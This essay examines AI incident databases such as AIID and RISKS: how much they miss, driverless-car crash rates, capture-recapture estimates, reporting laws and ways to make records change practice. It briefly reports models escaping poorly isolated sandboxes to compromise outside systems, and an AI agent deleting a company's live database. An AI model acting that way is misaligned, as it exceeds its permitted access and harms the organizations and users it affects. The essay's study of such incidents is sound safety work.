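| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |

By this estimate, total harm rose while each conversation became safer. The estimate of millions is probably too high, because OpenAI's test used conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better in typical ones. The improvement is also uncertain, because the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. The researchers gave only a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per conversation fell. Even if their totals are a hundred times too high, AIID holds a tiny fraction of the cases, and nobody could have learned the direction of the trend from its entries.

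### Crash reports for driverless cars

The best data is on driverless cars. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. A crash qualifies if, for instance, it sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian.

NHTSA's records show 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged only property. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4.

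The mileage is much less certain than the number of crashes. To estimate the 2025 mileage, the researchers divided the totals announced by Waymo, the largest operator, by its estimated share of all driverless miles. For that share, they averaged an industry estimate of about 49% and Waymo's 68% share of crash reports. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using the 49% figure and about 7.5 using the 68% figure. Either way, the rate fell by between a fifth and slightly over a half.

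The 68% figure should probably not be in the calculation. Using a company's share of crashes to estimate its share of miles assumes that it crashes as often per mile as its competitors, but whether it does is one of the things people want to find out. NHTSA could remove the need for such guesses by requiring companies to report their miles along with their crashes.

The crash count has flaws too. Two companies sometimes report the same crash. NHTSA also relaxed some of its reporting requirements in June 2025, so part of the decline could come from minor crashes that no longer had to be reported.

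Crash reports also leave out incidents without a crash. The incidents AIID added in summer 2026 include one in which a Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another in which a Waymo car drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. Journalists covered these incidents because they were strange and alarming. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis would want to know about them, but they would not appear in NHTSA's crash figures.

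### Estimating the total from two databases

Ecologists sometimes estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and checking how many they caught both times. The same method can estimate how many incidents two databases have missed:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents in the two databases, m is the number that are in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the first database has 300 incidents, the second has 200, and they share 60. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 300 incidents, or a fifth. If it finds a fifth of all incidents, then its 200 are a fifth of the total:

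300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

Together the databases hold 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 are missing from both.

This works only if the databases are independent, meaning that incidents in one are no more likely than others to appear in the second. Databases that rely on the same newspapers are not independent, since both will include the robotaxi crash in San Francisco and miss the credit-scoring program.

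Suppose journalists covered 1,000 incidents and missed another 4,000, and each database picked at random from the covered ones. The formula would give 1,000, which leaves out every incident the journalists missed. In practice the picks aren't random, because prominent stories are more likely to reach both databases. If that raises the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate falls to 500, half the number of incidents in the news.

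The real databases are clearly linked. *Whose Risks Count?* could match some of their records just by looking for the same news article or AIID number.

Matching errors usually raise the estimate instead. The language model was instructed to keep two records separate when a match was uncertain, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match removes an incident. This rule is sensible for building a collection, but it reduces the measured overlap. If the model recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 1,500.

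Aviation researchers have run into the same difficulty with much better records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) merges accident records from 128 sources but drops an estimate of this type because its lists were not independent. For AI incidents, the formula is most useful as a rough minimum, provided somebody has matched the records carefully.

A second list that did not come from the news would be better. For example, checking how many of NHTSA's 1,021 crashes from 2025 are in AIID would measure AIID's coverage directly, although only for crashes.

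### Laws that require reports

Companies will increasingly have to report some AI incidents whether or not a journalist finds out. The main laws requiring this are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient and deadline | Start date | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | National authorities, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and infrastructure | In practice, probably December 2027 | No duty to publish |
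| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm, and some security breaches and losses of control | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | An anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
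| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar events | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | January 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |

The European dates changed under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

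The effect on incident reports is less clear, but Article 73 will probably have little to cover until the delayed rules apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists those rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but it depends on the delayed sections to determine which systems are high-risk.

The European Commission is also still working on its guidance for Article 73. It published a draft in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on serious incidents among the Commission's plans for 2026.

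Even when these laws are fully in force, they will do little for public databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports will go to different authorities, with no instruction to combine or publish them. The 2026 amendment makes reporting slightly less fragmented. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office will receive some serious incident reports and will be the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

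The American laws have much higher thresholds. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Neither state's law would cover the payroll chatbot that wrongly told a nurse she was owed nothing, or the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Such failures are much more typical of AIID's entries than catastrophes are. None of the four duties requires a company to state in its incident reports how much its system was used, so the reports won't provide rates either.

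### The open letter on containment failures

Developers usually use a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be isolated from real systems, to test whether a model can break into computers. In several recent cases, models escaped badly isolated sandboxes and compromised outside organizations' systems. In October 2026, scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, which had 420 signatories.

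The letter asks organizations that test such models to keep them disconnected from the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to set standards for safer forms of access and record containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public, though the letter gives no deadline.

Some testers already disclose incidents voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, published a report on an incident in its own cybersecurity testing and included the exact prompt it had used. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, said that detail was missing from accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic.

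Containment failures would be a good place to start mandatory reporting. They are easier to define than most AI harms, and relatively few organizations run containment tests. Those organizations also know how many tests they have run, so the new body could ask for that number and calculate a failure rate.

### What different kinds of reporting reveal

Mandatory reporting can reveal incidents too minor for journalists to write about, such as a dented door on a driverless car. But companies will tend to report little beyond what the law requires.

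American securities law, for example, requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 incidents and found that in half of them, the companies involved had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of social harms such as damage to democratic debate. This difference is roughly what we should expect, because the law concerns risks to investors.

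The filings also show how disclosure can become routine. The share of companies that mentioned any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. But when a company first disclosed a type of risk, it had been involved in an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most companies seem to have been responding to the general worry about AI after ChatGPT's release rather than to their own failures. Crash reporting avoids this because NHTSA asks about specific events instead of risks.

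A duty to report known incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep logs and by inspecting those logs.

Voluntary disclosure can provide more detail, since an organization that wants others to learn from its mistake has a reason to explain what happened. But it is a poor basis for comparing organizations, because the most candid one will seem to have the most failures. Even in aviation, people withhold voluntary reports because they fear blame or worry about their careers, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*.

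Confidential reporting, as in NASA's system for pilots, addresses that fear and is probably the best way to learn about near misses. But it helps other organizations only if somebody publishes the accounts without names, as NASA does. Financial regulators send confidential warnings to senior managers at banks, and Gupta and colleagues say that these rarely become public. Other firms cannot learn from warnings that stay confidential.

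Removing names from reports would also work less well for the most advanced AI than for aviation. There are thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so readers could identify the company from a detailed account even without its name. Removing names could still protect the engineer who wrote the account, and engineers are often the ones who know about a near miss.

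No single reporting system would suit every kind of incident. A law could require companies to report a short list of clearly defined events, along with how much people used the AI system involved, while engineers could report near misses confidentially. Journalists would still need to report failures that nobody had thought to list, such as a driverless car getting in the way of an ambulance.

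## Whether recorded incidents change practice

AIID is intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who would look up past failures to avoid repeating them, but its best-documented users are researchers and teachers. The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* lists dozens of publications from 2023 alone that cite the database, including doctoral theses and the Risk Management Playbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Researchers often classify the incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions one team that reviewed 321 incidents to classify AI's risks to privacy, and another that reviewed 283 to classify system failures. These citations show that incident records are useful for writing papers, but they don't show that anyone built a system differently because of them.

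### Teaching

*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a trial of the database in an 80-minute class at the start of a graduate course on AI and society. Each student looked through ten incidents, chose one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted it.

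Thirty of the 36 students completed questionnaires both before and after the class. Two-thirds said the database had made them more motivated to take the course. More students than before picked safety or accountability as the most urgent value for AI, and fewer picked fairness, privacy or transparency. The study had no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so students may have wanted to please them. Most students thought AI engineers had a crucial role in preventing harm, but using the database did not give them a better idea of what engineers should do.

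Feffer and colleagues think AI failures recur largely because practitioners don't know about earlier ones. They cite Google's software, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's, which labelled Black men as primates in 2021. But Google's mistake was famous, and someone at Meta had very likely heard of it. Lawyers also kept citing invented cases after newspapers around the world had covered the first fine for doing so. A required test or an automatic check would probably have helped more in these cases than another reminder.

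### Companies and regulators

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in finance, consulting, government, research and other fields. They also surveyed 44 people, including 29 of the interviewees. Interviewees mostly relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and compliance teams in finance shared links to news stories. Of those surveyed, 42 said they would use published trends in AI incidents if they could trust them, but these are stated intentions from people interested enough to answer. Trends seemed least useful to interviewees who test models for safety or study how attackers might misuse them, because their priorities depend on what new models can do.

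Financial filings give some evidence of what companies do after an incident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, 5% of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed only afterwards. After 1% of the incidents, the company revised an existing warning to mention something specific to the incident, such as the product involved. But filings are written for investors, so a company may have changed its product without reporting the change in its filings.

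There is less evidence about regulators. Government interviewees told Mengesha and colleagues that even a minimum estimate of how often a harm occurs would help them assess risks. An EU policy adviser wanted a central source of trends to help update the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. NIST's staff knew about AIID, since NIST cited it. But a regulator that needs complete data has to collect its own, as NHTSA does for driverless cars.

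The clearest documented improvements followed the publication of named organizations' safety records or error rates. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a study in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases, outsiders could measure the same organization again later, which they usually cannot do with a news story about a single incident.

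Companies do change their designs after their own incidents, as Replit and Railway did. But Railway acted only after the PocketOS deletion, although Replit's incident had been public for nine months.

According to the obituary that Goodfellow forwarded, Neumann started a project in 2010 on computer hardware that blocks the most common kinds of security flaw, and companies such as Google and Microsoft are adopting the design, called CHERI. CHERI is a documented change in design aimed at flaws that RISKS had reported for decades, but RISKS was probably not the main cause. Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)* (2026) traces the ideas to an operating system project that began in 1973, twelve years before the first issue of RISKS.

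### Tools that find similar incidents

Even developers who know about an incident database may consult it too late. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that developers often skip risk assessment early in a project and focus on testing later, when the design is harder to change.

Some tools therefore bring past incidents to the developer. One, Farsight, shows people relevant reports while they write instructions for a language model. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that takes a description of a new product and suggests five incidents from AIAAIC. It compares products with incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. For a digital wallet, it suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations.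 A simpler tool that compared only wording suggested a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train an AI system.

The language model GPT-4o chose RiskLens's suggestion over the simpler tool's in 86% of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o also provided the ratings used to train RiskLens, so RiskLens may have done well partly because it learned to match those ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which makes this less of a concern.

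Tang and colleagues then asked 21 graduate students and researchers to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 criteria, including clarity and completeness. But the study had no control group, and people might rate a second attempt higher even without the tool. The study also did not test whether the plans led to safer products.

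### From a report to a prevented failure

Suppose a newspaper reports that the payroll company underpaid its night workers. Four more things have to happen before the report reliably protects workers elsewhere:

1. Someone investigates, and finds that nobody compared the new version's results with the old one's.
2. Someone writes a specific recommendation, such as running every update on last month's hours before release.
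3. Someone gives the recommendation to people who can act on it, such as the engineering managers of other payroll companies.
4. Someone checks later whether those companies followed it.

Between them, the NTSB and NASA's reporting system do most of this for aviation. RISKS and AIID have done much less of it:

| Step | RISKS | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | No investigators, though readers sometimes worked out a cause | No investigators, and few official responses from companies |
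| Specific recommendation | Scattered through readers' messages and Neumann's columns | No field for one |
| Delivery to someone who can act | Went to whoever subscribed or read ACM's magazine | Names the developer, but leaves makers of similar systems to find the entry |
| Checking | Occasional follow-ups by readers | Later news about the same incident, if someone submits it |

AIID's editors have tried to fill the first gap by recording official responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* found responses to only 48 of 962 incidents, and to 5.8% of those added since the effort began in 2023. A response can be just an acknowledgement, while an investigation provides much more. The researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, using detailed reports published by official investigators. Most AIID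 incidents have no such reports.

RISKS was weakest on the later steps. In *Computer-Related Risks and Remediation Challenges*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Neumann called for "considerably more attention to total-system and application assurance" in education and development. The advice is sensible, but it does not specify who should do what by when, so nobody could check later whether anyone had followed it.

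### Five additions and what they would cost

AIID adds about 50 incidents a month, which allows rough estimates of what each improvement would cost. The working times and salaries below are guesses.

Each incident record could link to earlier failures with the same mechanism. Software would suggest candidates and an editor would choose among them. At 15 minutes per incident, this would take about 12 hours a month for new entries and about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, for the existing 1,618.

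The software would have to be better than AIID's current tool, which matched the PocketOS deletion with an incident in which a robot fell into a fountain. The original version of RiskLens might also fail to match the deletion with the 2001 case of a Norwegian bank employee who wiped a data warehouse, because it gives the most weight to the type of technology and the employee was not using an AI agent. After their user study, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including the failure mechanism and existing safeguards, which an editor would want to compare.

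A field for known remedies would be harder to fill, because editors often cannot tell what caused a failure. New fields also tend to stay empty. Only about a quarter of AIID's incidents had labels for technical causes when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* appeared.

Editors could instead write one page for each common failure class and link incidents to it. Twenty pages at two days each would take 40 working days. Each remedy on a page would need a source and a publication date, so readers could tell which later failures were recurrences.

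Each recommendation could have a public status of "no reply", "rejected", "company says it is done" or "independently tested". Some tests are easy. For example, anyone with a Railway account could delete a test volume and try to restore it. It would be much harder to check whether a hospital's staff verify radiation doses by hand.

Following up on 100 recommendations a year at three hours each would take 300 hours. AIID cannot force companies to answer, and most of them probably wouldn't. But a bank choosing a hosting company could ask why a recommendation still had no reply.

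An AI incident database could alert developers of systems similar to the one that failed, but companies would first have to report what kinds of systems they build. A company can automatically check the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list for known flaws in the software it uses, but it cannot do this for a class of systems such as "agents that can delete live data".

Sending alerts takes almost no effort, but engineers will ignore them if there are too many. Because developers concentrate on testing, each alert should include a test to run, such as giving an agent a login problem in a staging environment and seeing whether it can delete anything live. Alerts would also have to be prompt. In 2023 Feffer and colleagues found that many of the news links submitted to AIID had been waiting one to two years for review.

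Neumann's death left RISKS without an editor. AIID has a written editorial guide and lets anyone download its data, so another group could take over the collection if it had money and experienced editors.

Two full-time editors at $120,000 a year each would cost $1.2 million over five years. A funder could commit the whole sum in advance, on condition that someone other than the lead editor runs the database alone for a month each year. This would test a handover while the lead editor is still available to help. Several funders would be safer than one, since AI companies have a conflict of interest and governments can cancel grants.

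If money is short, links and remedy pages should come first, because alerts and recommendations both depend on them.

### Objections

A company that describes its own mistake may attract lawsuits that a competitor avoids by hiding the same mistake. This may already deter many companies from reporting, since those in *Whose Risks Count?* reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Research cited there found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. That is mildly encouraging, although a general warning to investors is much easier to write than an account of one's own mistake.

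Confidential reporting of near misses would reduce the problem. Database operators could also choose not to rank companies by their number of entries. Confidentiality is harder to justify after serious harm, when victims have a good claim to know who was responsible.

Vivid cases can also distract people from common harms. Feffer and colleagues suspected that their students moved towards safety because the database had so many reports of incidents such as self-driving car accidents. If so, journalists' choice of stories affected which problems future engineers thought were urgent.

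Individual incidents are best used to learn how a failure happens, and other data to decide how much it matters. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and companies' own data for harms that are very common or too private for people to report. A remedy page could show such figures next to the incidents. Nobody has published these figures for most classes of failure, so vivid cases will probably keep getting too much attention.

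A third objection, which is partly right, is that past failures may not help with new ones. A database cannot include the first failure of its kind until it has happened, and if that failure is a catastrophe, learning from it afterwards may be too late. Developers therefore also need tests for dangers nobody has seen yet.

But many recent failures were not new. The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the AI-assisted attacks it reported in November 2026, and the PocketOS deletion repeated a much older mistake. RiskLens provides weaker evidence of this. It still outperformed the simpler tool on products from the 20 months after its training data ended, even though the share of products that were autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%. This shows that its method of comparison still worked, but it does not show that old incidents predicted new failures.

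### Measuring whether a database helps

A database is useful if organizations repeat fewer failures because of it. One measure is:

repeat rate = organizations that repeat the failure class within two years / organizations that were the subject of a recommendation

The rate at which organizations fix a problem after a recommendation means little without a comparison, because some would have fixed it anyway. Withholding safety advice to create a comparison group would be hard to justify. The editors could instead publish every recommendation, but message and regularly follow up with only a randomly chosen half of the organizations.

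Suppose 30% of organizations repeat the failure when the editors only publish the recommendation, and 15% do when the editors also follow up. The editors would need about 120 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At 120 recommendations a year, it would take two years to reach 240 organizations and two more to follow the last of them, so the test would take four years. If follow-up reduced the rate only to 20%, the editors would need about 290 organizations in each group.

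| Data needed | Possible source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| When each failure began | Incident records | *Whose Risks Count?* had to use the database's own date for 865 of its 1,901 incidents |
| Who was responsible | *Whose Risks Count?*, which links incidents to 328 companies | It covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator |
| Failure class | Editors who don't know which group an organization is in | Existing risk types are much broader than a remedy |
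| Date of the recommendation | Remedy pages and status records | AIID has neither |
| Amount of use | Companies or regulators | Companies seldom publish it |

Journalists may watch a company more closely after a public recommendation, and so find more of its repeat incidents. Mandatory reporting would reduce this bias. Driverless cars would be a good place to start, if NHTSA collected mileage as well as crash reports. Too few companies run them to form two groups of 120, but researchers could compare how often each company had one class of crash per million miles before and after a recommendation. If the companies made the recommended change at different times, and each company's rate fell soon after it did so, that would be fairly good evidence that the recommendation had helped.
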